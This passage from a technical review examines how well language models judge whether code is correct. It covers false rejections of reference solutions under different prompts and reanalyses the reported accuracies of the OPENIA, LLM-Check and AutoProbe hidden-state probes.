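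Dolcetti and colleagues also found no preference for a model's own code. With the reasoning prompt, Llama 3 70B did accept 68 per cent of its own broken functions and 43 per cent of the others. But it wrote only 31 broken functions, of which it accepted 21, Mixtral 18 and Llama 3 8B 16. These differences are too small to show that Llama 3 70B was unusually lenient towards its own code. Mixtral and Llama 3 8B were slightly stricter on their own broken functions than on other models', each accepting 46 per cent of their own, against 56 and 51 per cent respectively of the rest.

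The Llama 3 70B case shows why it isn't enough to compare a judge's error rate on its own code with its error rate on other code. Authors differ in how often their code fails and how easy their mistakes are to spot, so several judges need to see the same programs. Both studies did this, and neither shows that a model is worse at judging its own code. The judges saw each program in a fresh prompt with no author named, so the result may not apply to a model that reviews its code in the conversation where it wrote it.

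Another possible bias is a preference for code written by any language model over code written by people. He et al. list it among the biases that could affect judges of software, and note that researchers have barely studied such biases in this field.

### Reference solutions that judges rejected

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges using only correct code, so every No counted as an error. The code consisted of over 700 reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of algorithms with known bugs and their corrections.

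With the direct prompt, the model only had to answer Yes or No on whether the code meets the requirement. The second prompt also required an explanation. The third, the full prompt, further required a corrected version of the code if the answer was No.

A judge that outputs No for every program would also look overcritical in this design, so *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) pairs each correct program with a buggy version. It replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and adds two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives the percentage of reference solutions each judge rejected under the direct, explanation and full prompts, in that order.

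| Year | Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 47.6 / 78.0 / 89.0 | 36.3 / 61.8 / 69.1 | 37.5 / 50.0 / 70.0 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 43.3 / 47.0 | 33.5 / 35.1 / 38.5 | 27.5 / 25.0 / 27.5 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 30.5 / 33.0 | 43.1 / 33.9 / 44.7 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 25.0 |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
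| 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
| 2026 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| 2026 | Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

Even with the direct prompt, the judges rejected between a fifth and three quarters of the reference solutions. The longer prompts affected GPT-4o most. The decline in accuracy was small for the other models, though Jin and Chen (2025) described it as consistent across models. Gemini's rejection rate rose by at most 6 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fewer MBPP solutions when it also had to explain its judgment.

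Individual figures vary between studies and between runs. Under the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of the HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26.2 per cent in the second. A separate run of the full prompt in the second study gave a rejection rate of 46.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, 10 points above the figure in the table. Differences of a few points between prompts therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's increases on HumanEval and MBPP are much larger.

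On HumanEval, switching from the direct prompt to the full one reduced the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 4 of 164 to none, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. As a result, its balanced accuracy fell from about 86 to 63 per cent.

The share of warnings that are false depends on how much of the code is correct. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct and GPT-4o makes errors at the same rates as on HumanEval. With the direct prompt, it would flag about 21 correct programs and nearly all of the 20 broken ones, so half of its warnings would be false. With the full prompt, it would flag about 59 correct programs and all the broken ones, so three quarters of its warnings would be false.

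Some rejections may be reasonable because the task is ambiguous. An MBPP task can be a single sentence, such as an instruction to sort an array with heap sort, and the reference solution follows only one of several possible readings. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a judge may be marked wrong for following another plausible reading. Gu and colleagues also found HumanEval tasks ambiguous, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the original tests and 95 per cent of the extra ones. Ambiguity could help explain why all five judges in the 2026 study rejected more solutions on MBPP than on HumanEval under the direct prompt. It can't explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many MBPP solutions under the full prompt as under the direct one, because the tasks and the code were the same.

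### Why a request for a fix can raise rejections

In these prompts, as in the C experiment, the verdict comes before the explanation, so writing the explanation cannot have led the judges away from the right answer. Something in the instructions changed GPT-4o's verdict.

Jin and Chen call the effect overcorrection. In their account, a model that has to justify its answer and then repair the code starts to assume that the code has a defect. The full prompt may encourage this, since it asks for the explanation and the repair only "if your answer was NO". In the text models learn from, a request to say what is wrong and fix it also probably accompanies broken code in most cases. Neither idea has been tested directly.

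The explanations offer some indirect support. In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. GPT-4o had contradicted itself in 61 answers, and in 93 per cent of those it said No and then argued that the code was right. This would be expected if the prompt pushes the verdict towards No before the model has written any analysis. Gemini mostly did the opposite, saying Yes and then describing defects in 88 per cent of its 147 contradictory answers.

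When judges correctly rejected a buggy program under the full prompt, their explanations named the right type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of the low false-acceptance rates may therefore reflect a general tendency to say No.

The effect varies by model. Asking only for an explanation sharply raised rejections by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, but it barely affected Gemini and made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, Mistral also accepted more buggy programs, 14.6 per cent instead of 6.7. Adding the repair step raised Mistral's rejections well above their original level. Newer models can shift similarly, as GPT-5.2-Codex did when Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs.

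GPT-4o may make these errors because its threshold for answering Yes has shifted, while it still ranks correct programs above buggy ones, or because it has become worse at telling them apart. The probability of Yes for each program would help distinguish these explanations, but Jin and Chen report only verdicts.

### A correct function and two bad objections

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main reason given. The most common was a claimed logic error (48.2 per cent), often without an example input that would show it. Next came a requirement that was not in the task (14.1 per cent), a claimed mistake at a boundary (13.2 per cent) and a misreading of the task (11.7 per cent). Complaints about style or speed were rare.

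The repaired version of `add_odds`, which sums the odd numbers at even positions, illustrates such a rejection. The judge's answers in this example are invented.

```python
def add_odds(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(0, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
            total += numbers[i]
    return total
```

Under the full prompt, the judge first writes NO and then has to justify it. It objects that the function skips negative odd numbers, because −3 divided by 2 leaves a remainder of −1. That is true in C, but in Python `-3 % 2` is 1, so the function was already correct. The judge's repair replaces `== 1` with `!= 0`, which makes no difference to the result. On the list [-3, 4, 5], both versions return −3 + 5 = 2.

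A judge that misreads the task could do more harm by reintroducing the bug that the repair removed. If it counts positions from one, it will call the starting value 0 a boundary error and change it to 2 − 1 = 1.

### Better prompts, and running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen tried two other prompts in 2025. In the first, the model lists what the task requires, checks the code against each item and then gives a verdict. In the second, it summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two. Both prompts drop the request for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. The table gives rejection rates for reference solutions under the direct, checklist and comparison prompts, in that order.

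| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 / 28.0 / 14.6 | 36.3 / 51.7 / 31.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 32.3 / 26.2 | 33.5 / 30.9 / 37.5 | 27.5 / 17.5 / 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 17.1 / 22.0 | 43.1 / 33.9 / 37.3 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 17.5 |

Each prompt lowered rejections in seven of the nine cases. GPT-4o gained the most from the comparison, but the checklist raised its rejections on MBPP by 15 points. All the programs in this test were correct, so a prompt that made the judge accept everything would have scored perfectly. Without buggy programs, the test cannot show how much of the gain came from better judgement rather than greater leniency.

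The 2026 remedy uses the judge's fix as evidence. When a judge says No and offers a fix, Jin and Chen run the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task. If both versions pass and behave alike, as with the needless change to `add_odds`, the verdict becomes Yes. It also becomes Yes if the original passes and the fix fails, as with the change of starting position. If only the fix passes, the verdict stays No. If both fail, the judge gets up to two more attempts after seeing the failed tests.

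Averaged over the five models, this cut false rejections under the full prompt from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent on HumanEval, from 69.0 to 28.9 on MBPP and from 51.0 to 24.0 on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by no more than 2.5 points. But the method requires running the code, and avoiding that is the main advantage of using a judge. It also relies on the benchmark's own tests, and someone who has those can run the program against them without a judge. A fairer test for everyday use would allow only the tests that GPT-4o writes.

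### Where "overconfident" is the right word

Papers often summarize these findings by calling language models overconfident about code. That description fits the percentages that models stated in the calibration studies, but it holds for plain verdicts only in some cases.

It holds for the judges in Dolcetti and colleagues' experiment under the plain prompt, on C functions written by the same four models. In Gu and colleagues' experiment on model-written Python, with worked examples and reasoning, it holds for CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. It also does not hold for Llama 3 8B under the combined prompt on C functions.

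Jin and Chen's 2026 study found the opposite. It tested five judges with three prompts on three benchmarks, and in 42 of the 45 combinations the judge rejected correct code at a higher rate than it accepted buggy code. The three exceptions were all on QuixBugs. Two were ties, and in the third Mistral Small wrongly accepted more programs than it wrongly rejected. The judges had not written any of the code. The correct programs were reference solutions, and most of the buggy ones were versions with a planted fault, which may be easier to catch than the plausible mistakes a language model makes itself.

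Newer models alone don't account for the reversal. With a short prompt and no examples, Llama 3 8B rejected 5 per cent of working C functions, while Llama 3.1 8B, the next version at the same size, rejected 57 per cent of correct HumanEval solutions and 75 per cent of correct MBPP solutions. The tests also differed in programming language, prompt wording and who or what wrote the code, and no one has varied these one at a time. A useful experiment would give one judge the same prompt for correct and broken programs, with some of each written by people and some by models.

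A model can also reject too much of its own code, as gpt-oss-20b did in the experiment by Campos and colleagues. Bui and colleagues attribute their code models' poor self-assessments to overconfidence, but Code Llama-7B seems to have rejected nearly all of its HumanEval solutions.

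## A model's verdict on its own code compared with a probe

Bui and colleagues had five code models judge whether programs they had written were correct. For each model, a probe called OPENIA predicted the same thing from the hidden states the model had computed while writing. OPENIA reached up to twice the accuracy of the model's own judgment. But on HumanEval, three of the five models each gave the same answer for essentially every program, and for two of the models OPENIA did worse than simply calling every program correct.

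### Five models and two ways of splitting the data

The models were DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, Code Llama with 7 and 13 billion, and Magicoder with 7 billion. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in HumanEval and to each of 500 problems from MBPP. The solutions were labelled as correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' own tests. On HumanEval, the pass rate ranged from 39 per cent for Code Llama-7B to 79 per cent for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B.

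One HumanEval task asks for a function, `below_zero`, that takes a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever drops below zero. DeepSeek Coder-6.7B answers with an introductory sentence, the function, and a paragraph explaining it. OPENIA's input is the last layer's hidden state at the last token, so here it comes from the end of the explanation and can reflect the task, the code and the model's commentary. Bui and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, with 50 passes through the training data.

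Two tests split the data differently. In the cross-benchmark test, the probe trains on a model's MBPP solutions and then classifies the same model's HumanEval solutions. In the cross-task test, it trains on solutions to nine tenths of the tasks in a benchmark and classifies solutions to the remaining tenth. The second test is easier because the test tasks have the same style and prompt wording as the training tasks, and a similar pass rate.

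### The published accuracies

The next table gives accuracy in the cross-benchmark test. The majority shares are calculated from the paper's label counts. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ are the classifiers trained on the finished code, and LLM-Check is an untrained score based on a model's internals.

| Author of the code | Majority share | Self-assessment | o4-mini | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | LLM-Check | OPENIA |
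|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The cross-task results are closer together:

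| Author of the code | Self-assessment | o4-mini | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | LLM-Check | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Magicoder-7B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

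On HumanEval, o4-mini is far ahead of everything else without any labels. In the cross-task test, it is level with OPENIA for Code Llama-7B, behind for two other models and ahead for another two. A tenth of either benchmark is at most 50 tasks, and ten solutions to one task tend to pass or fail together, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version covered four models and did not include o4-mini or LLM-Check. In the first version, Bui and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.69 and a weighted recall of 0.75 for OPENIA on Code Llama-7B in the cross-task test. These two measures must be equal, and the revised version gives 0.75 for both.

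### Three judges that never changed their answer

When Code Llama-7B judges its own HumanEval solutions, its scores match those of a judge that always answers "incorrect". The same check works for the other models. The expected scores below are calculated from the label counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Judge | Solutions that passed | Published accuracy, precision, F1 | Constant answer | Expected accuracy, precision, F1 |
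|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 39% | 0.61, 0.37, 0.46 | "incorrect" | 0.61, 0.37, 0.46 |
| Magicoder-7B | 73% | 0.27, 0.07, 0.11 | "incorrect" | 0.27, 0.07, 0.11 |
| Code Llama-13B | 41% | 0.41, 0.16, 0.23 | "correct" | 0.41, 0.16, 0.23 |

The precision figures leave almost no room for other answers.

DeepSeek Coder-1.3B did vary its answers. Its scores are consistent with it accepting about 18 per cent of its programs as correct, although 53 per cent passed.

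Bui and colleagues blame overconfidence for the poor self-assessments, but on HumanEval this fits only Code Llama-13B. Their own example, DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, accepted fewer programs than were correct. Of its 1,640 solutions, 1,294 (79 per cent) passed and 346 failed. Its verdicts were right for 32 per cent of the solutions, or about 525. Even if all 525 right verdicts were acceptances of correct code and it also accepted all 346 broken programs, it would have accepted only 871 programs, or 53 per cent. An overconfident judge that accepted everything would have had an accuracy of 0.79.

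The real number of acceptances was probably much lower than 871. In fact, no combination of answers to these 1,640 programs reproduces all the published scores for this judge, so either one of the scores is wrong or the judge's test set was slightly different. The scores would fit a set in which 75 per cent of the programs passed and the judge accepted only 11 per cent. (They would equally fit a set in which 25 per cent passed and the judge accepted 89 per cent, but this model's HumanEval pass rate is nowhere near 25 per cent.)

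In the cross-task test, the same model seems to have accepted nearly everything instead of rejecting nearly everything. Its accuracy of 0.68, precision of 0.78 and F1 of 0.57 are consistent with accepting about 98 per cent of a set in which two thirds of the programs were correct. The reversal is more likely to come from a difference in the prompts or in how a script read the answers than from a change in how the model judges short Python functions.

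### Answers that a script could not read

Bui and colleagues took their prompt design from *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024). In that paper, Ji, Chen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether it could answer a query accurately, before it had tried. The prompt told the model to reply only "yes" or "no" and not to answer the query. The model said yes almost every time, and its recall for queries it could answer was 99 per cent. Bui and colleagues instead ask about a finished program.

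Small code models don't always follow an instruction to answer yes or no, and may write a paragraph or more code instead. A script then has to turn that text into a verdict. If the model never gives a plain answer, a script that looks for "yes" and counts anything else as "no" will record every verdict as "incorrect", while one that looks for "no" and counts anything else as "yes" will record every verdict as "correct". The same failure to follow the instruction could therefore explain both results.

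The first version of the paper adds to the suspicion, because there Bui and colleagues describe the models as base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions. In the revised version they call the models instruction-tuned, but the self-assessment scores of the four models that appear in both versions are identical. If base models produced those scores, unreadable answers would not be surprising.

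This doesn't prove that parsing failed, since a model could actually have answered "no" 1,640 times. The released prompts are a good place to start checking, and counting how many of the raw replies contain a yes or a no would settle the question. Until then, the self-assessment column is weak evidence about how well these models can judge their own code. The paper's largest improvements are also measured against this column. The claim of doubled accuracy rests on comparisons such as 0.56 with 0.27 for Magicoder, where the baseline is a judge that rejected everything. Answering "yes" every time would have raised that judge's accuracy to 0.73, well above the probe's 0.56.

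### OPENIA and the majority share

OPENIA beat the majority share on HumanEval for three models, by 13 points for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, 8 for Code Llama-7B and 5 for Code Llama-13B. It fell below the majority share for the other two, scoring 0.65 against 0.79 for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B and 0.56 against 0.73 for Magicoder.

A probe can score below the majority share and still carry information, as gpt-oss-20b's verdicts on its LiveCodeBench solutions did. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published scores and label counts, is a better guide here. It is about 0.66 for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B and Code Llama-7B, 0.63 for Code Llama-13B, 0.58 for Magicoder and 0.54 for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, where chance is 0.50. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, about 81 per cent of the programs the probe accepted passed, but so did about 74 per cent of those it rejected, so a developer would gain very little from its verdict.

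The probe's weakness may come partly from its cut-off for accepting a solution. It learned this cut-off from MBPP, where 64 per cent of Magicoder's solutions passed. On HumanEval, 73 per cent of the model's solutions passed, but the probe accepted only about half. A ranking score such as AUC would show how much of the weakness comes from the cut-off and how much from the signal. Bui and colleagues used accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which all depend on the cut-off.

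The cross-task results are stronger. The paper's tables don't give the label counts for those test sets, but we can infer them when a model gives the same answer for every program, because its accuracy then equals the share of that label. Code Llama-13B's self-assessments are consistent with a single repeated answer that was right for 38 per cent of the programs. The majority label's share would then be 62 per cent, and OPENIA's accuracy of 78 per cent is 16 points above that. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, OPENIA is about 13 points above the majority share.

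The result for Code Llama-7B is less clear because two sets of reported scores cannot describe the same set of programs. The scores for the model's self-assessments are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, which would put OPENIA 25 points ahead. But LLM-Check's scores for the same model and test (accuracy 0.66, precision 0.45) are possible only if about two thirds of the programs had the same label, which would cut the lead to 8 points.

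### How much the labels explain

The CodeBERT and CodeT5+ classifiers control for the probe's use of labels. OPENIA's accuracy was on average 7 points higher than that of the better classifier for each model in the cross-task test, and 5 points higher on HumanEval. The HumanEval average is raised considerably by DeepSeek Coder-1.3B, where OPENIA led by 16 points. For the other four models, the difference ranged from −1 to +6 points. These gaps are much smaller than those between OPENIA and the self-assessments.

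The comparison with text classifiers may overstate what the hidden states add, because the classifiers were given only the finished code, not the task. The broken version of `add_odds`, which sums the odd numbers at odd positions, is a correct solution to a different task, and nothing in the code shows which positions the user wanted. The last hidden state can draw on the task description and on any explanation that follows the code. Part of OPENIA's lead could come from that extra text. A classifier trained on the description and the code together would be a fairer control.

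### A score from the model's internals without training

*LLM-Check* uses the model's internals, as OPENIA does, but trains nothing. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues designed it to find hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in ordinary text. They run a model once over a prompt and a response and compute several summary numbers.

The Hidden Score starts by collecting the hidden states of all m tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix H:

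Hidden Score = (1/m) · log det(HᵀH)

The determinant is large when the tokens' vectors are long and point in many different directions, and close to zero when some of them nearly repeat each other. Dividing by m removes the direct effect of sequence length.

The Attention Score uses the weights with which each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. The weights for one token add up to 1. No token can draw on a later one, so the matrix of weights has only zeros above its diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. These are the weights a_jj that each token j gives to itself:

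Attention Score = (1/m) · Σ log a_jj

If three tokens have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on themselves, the score is (0 − 0.69 − 0.69) / 3 = −0.46. A model computes many such matrices in each layer, and the method combines their scores. Other scores in the set measure how improbable the response's tokens were or how uncertain the model was about each one. The verdict depends on whether a score is above or below a threshold.

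Sriramanan and colleagues tried this on passages in which people had marked false statements. Half of the passages contained at least one. The Attention Score from layer 21 of Llama 2 7B had an AUC of 0.72, while asking the same model whether the passage was true gave 0.50, which is chance. The Attention Score's results vary widely between layers, and the best layer differs between models. Although there is no classifier to train, choosing the layer and the threshold still requires a few labelled examples.

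LLM-Check's accuracy on HumanEval was between 0.56 and 0.61, which was better than always guessing the more common label only for DeepSeek Coder-1.3B. OPENIA was more accurate than LLM-Check by an average of 13 percentage points in the cross-task test but only 5 on HumanEval, where LLM-Check did better for Magicoder (0.60 to 0.56). So training on labels helps a great deal when new tasks resemble the training tasks, but much of that benefit disappears on another benchmark.

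### Which layer and which token

Bui and colleagues used the last layer for the main comparison because it is closest to the model's output, but it was rarely the best layer. For standalone functions, F1 peaked at layer 28 of 32 for Magicoder, layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B and layer 16 for Code Llama-7B. The first layer was poor, with an F1 of 0.59 for Code Llama. Because the best layer differs by model, a user would have to find it with labelled programs outside the final test set. The main results use the last layer throughout, so they didn't need this search and are, if anything, a little low.

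They also compared four token positions, the first and last of the whole response and the first and last of the code. In the first layer, where a hidden state reflects little beyond its own token, the choice of position mattered a lot. In the last layer, the last token of the code gave the best results, but for Magicoder the F1 stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 at all four positions.

That narrow range is more informative than the best score, because it shows that a probe reached at least 0.74 at the first token of the response, before Magicoder had written any code. Waiting for the whole program added at most 0.04. The probe must therefore mostly be predicting whether the model will solve the task, and it would give similar scores to a correct and a broken solution to the same problem. For Code Llama the range was wider, from 0.66 to 0.75, so more of the signal could come from the code itself.

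OPENIA's results by task difficulty fit this reading. Bui and colleagues had the code models sort the HumanEval tasks into five levels, from very easy to very hard. OPENIA's F1 was 0.75 on easy tasks, about 0.60 on medium ones and higher again on hard ones. A probe that only estimated difficulty would produce this pattern, because solutions to easy tasks mostly pass, solutions to hard tasks mostly fail, and outcomes on medium tasks are harder to predict. Bui and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of the model's confidence, which would also produce it.

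Ji and colleagues have a related result on text, where they used a probe to predict from the hidden state at the end of a query whether Llama 2 7B would answer it well. When they replaced Llama 2's hidden states with Mistral 7B's, accuracy fell by less than 4 points on each of four kinds of task. Mistral's hidden states are computed without any information from inside Llama 2, so most of the signal must reflect the query and how hard it is for models of that size.

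### When the prompt template changes

For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, OPENIA's F1 fell from 0.79 in the cross-task test to 0.67 in the cross-benchmark test. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to the different prompt templates in MBPP and HumanEval. Hidden states partly reflect a prompt's wording, so a probe can rely on features that disappear when the wording changes. They add that classifiers that process the finished code without the prompt do not show this drop.

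Their own tables disagree on the last point. The F1 scores below are for the cross-task test and then the cross-benchmark test.

| Author of the code | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | OPENIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-1.3B | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.67 |
| Code Llama-7B | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Code Llama-13B | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
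| Magicoder-7B | 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.58 |

Both text classifiers' scores fell for every model, by an average of 0.17 for CodeBERT and 0.12 for CodeT5+, the same as for OPENIA. Only CodeT5+'s score on DeepSeek Coder-6.7B, the model the paper discusses, barely changed. Switching benchmarks also changes the tasks, the style of the solutions and the pass rate, and these affect any trained classifier.

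The template probably matters to some extent. In a preliminary experiment, Bui and colleagues trained the probe on a mixture of prompts, and its accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.72. To measure the effect properly, one would keep the tasks fixed and change only the template.

### Errors, length and programming language

Bui and colleagues also sorted the failing programs by what went wrong when the tests ran. The counts match those for Code Llama-7B on HumanEval, with 644 correct programs and 996 incorrect ones. Of the incorrect programs, 825 ran and returned a wrong result. F1 for detecting failures was 0.82 overall, highest for programs that ran out of time (0.89) and lowest for those that tried to read past the end of a list (0.73). Bui and colleagues suggest that such list errors depend on the input and so leave less trace in the hidden states than errors visible in the code, such as an undefined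 variable.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because Bui and colleagues calculated them within each category. Every program in the category "out of time" is incorrect, so a rejection there can't be wrong. Precision is therefore 1, and F1 becomes 2r / (1 + r), where r is the share of failures that the probe caught. An F1 of 0.82 means that it caught about 70 per cent. The 0.73 for list errors corresponds to about 11 of 19 programs, and the 0.89 for time-outs to 8 of 10. These samples are too small to support a theory about kinds of error. For correct programs, an F1 of 0.75 calculated the same way means that the probe recognised 60 per cent.

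F1 was 0.81 for programs of up to 30 tokens, fell to 0.66 for those of 51 to 70 tokens, and recovered for longer ones. Bui and colleagues attribute the recovery to the richer context in longer code. But pass rates also change with length, and F1 changes with the pass rate even if a probe's ability to separate correct code from incorrect code stays the same.

The test across programming languages used a version of HumanEval that poses the same problems in eight languages, with solutions written by DeepSeek Coder-6.7B. The OPENIA probe was trained on seven languages and tested on the eighth each time. Its F1 averaged 0.75, against 0.68 for CodeT5+ and 0.61 for CodeBERT, and ranged from 0.64 for shell scripts to 0.88 for TypeScript. On Python, OPENIA scored 0.67 and CodeBERT only 0.37.

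Bui and colleagues conclude that hidden states capture programming principles that hold across languages, but their design allows a simpler explanation. If the model usually fails a problem in Java, it will probably also fail it in Python, and the probe's training data already contained the Java solutions and their labels. The probe could therefore predict the result by recognising the problem, without assessing the code. Holding out the problems as well as the language would rule this out.

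### Choosing among several solutions

A probe's score can also be used to choose a solution. The model writes several candidates for a task, and the developer receives the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with this step.

| Author of the code | Cross-benchmark | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder-6.7B | 75 / 77 | 63 / 67 |
| Code Llama-7B | 60 / 61 | 51 / 57 |
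| Magicoder-7B | 74 / 76 | 69 / 73 |

The gains are 1 or 2 points on HumanEval and 4 to 6 in the cross-task test. They are small for a probe with an accuracy near 0.78, but they make sense if the probe mostly predicts whether a task is hard, because difficulty is the same for every candidate for a given task and cannot help choose among them. The starting figure of 60 per cent for Code Llama-7B is also odd, since the label counts put its HumanEval pass rate at 39 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is close to the share that failed, 61 per cent.

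Predicting a task's difficulty does help when the probe is used to discard every solution it rejects, because this removes most attempts at hard tasks. Bui and colleagues report that discarding these solutions raised the pass rate of the remaining programs by 6 to 86 per cent in relative terms, with the largest gains on repository code, but it leaves the developer with no solution for some tasks. They also state that programs labelled "correct" passed at rates 50 to 250 per cent higher than those labelled "incorrect". That can't hold for every model, since the implied pass rates for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B on HumanEval are 81 and 74 per cent, a relative difference of less than 10 per cent.

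Another proposal is to rank models without running tests, by the share of each model's programs that its probe accepts. On HumanEval, this share had a correlation of 0.99 with the true pass rate across the five models. But each probe was trained on labelled MBPP solutions from its own model, so its training data already reflected how often that model succeeds. The MBPP pass rates alone have a correlation of 0.96 with the HumanEval pass rates. With only five models, the difference between 0.96 and 0.99 is too small to show that the probes help.

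### The cost of a probe for each model

Once trained, OPENIA needs very little compute because the model already produces the hidden states while writing the code, whereas a judge has to process the task and program again as a new prompt. The text classifiers took about 83 minutes to train, almost all of it spent encoding the programs, a step that OPENIA doesn't need.

Preparing the training data takes the most time. It took 86 hours for 24,890 programs, which equals one model's ten solutions to each of the 2,489 tasks in the three benchmarks. At about 12 seconds per program, data for all five models would take roughly 18 days on one graphics processor if the others run at a similar speed. A developer who changes to a new model has to collect the data again, because a probe fits the hidden states of only one model.

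A probe may work with fewer training programs. For DeepSeek Coder-6.7B in the cross-task test, training on a fifth of the data gave an accuracy of 0.71, about 5 points above the majority share implied by that model's self-assessments. Training on three fifths gave 0.77, and adding the rest helped little.

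## Repository code, compile errors and security flaws

The best layer for OPENIA depends on both the model and the kind of task. For Code Llama-7B, Bui and colleagues found that the best layer was in the middle of the network for standalone functions, but at the end for functions inside a larger project. AutoProbe, a successor from the same group, learns which hidden states to use. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compares AutoProbe with zero-shot judges on OPENIA's five models and Code Gemma-7B. The comparison covers functional correctness, whether the code runs at all, and whether it is free of security flaws.

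### How AutoProbe weights hidden states

AutoProbe uses four tokens, the first and last of the whole response and the first and last of the code inside it. It takes each token's hidden state from every k-th layer, starting with the first. With k = 4 and a 32-layer model, it takes 32 of the 1,920 hidden states for a 60-token program.

Each hidden state h_i gets a weight between 0 and 1:

α_i = exp(w · h_i + b) / Σ_j exp(w · h_j + b)

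The weights add up to 1. If three states had scores w · h of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The constant b appears in every term and cancels, so it doesn't affect the weights. The weights depend on the hidden states, so they can differ from program to program.

AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight and pools the results into one vector, for example by summing them or by keeping the largest value in each position (max pooling). A classifier the same size as OPENIA's then uses that vector to classify the program. Training fits w and the classifier together on labelled programs.

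Vu and colleagues tested these parts on CodeGemma-7B's solutions to MBPP, training on nine tenths of the tasks. F1 was 0.69 when every state had the same weight and 0.76 with learned weights. Max pooling raised it to 0.79. Replacing the network with a plain weighted sum gave 0.77, so the intermediate layers added nothing. Using the states of all tokens, up to 256, lowered F1 to about 0.70 and took 18 times as much memory. These results come from one model and about 50 test tasks, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

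When trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, AutoProbe averaged 0.67 accuracy over the six models, compared with 0.64 for OPENIA. Like OPENIA, it scored below the majority share for DeepSeek Coder-6.7B (0.71 against 0.79) and Magicoder (0.69 against 0.73).

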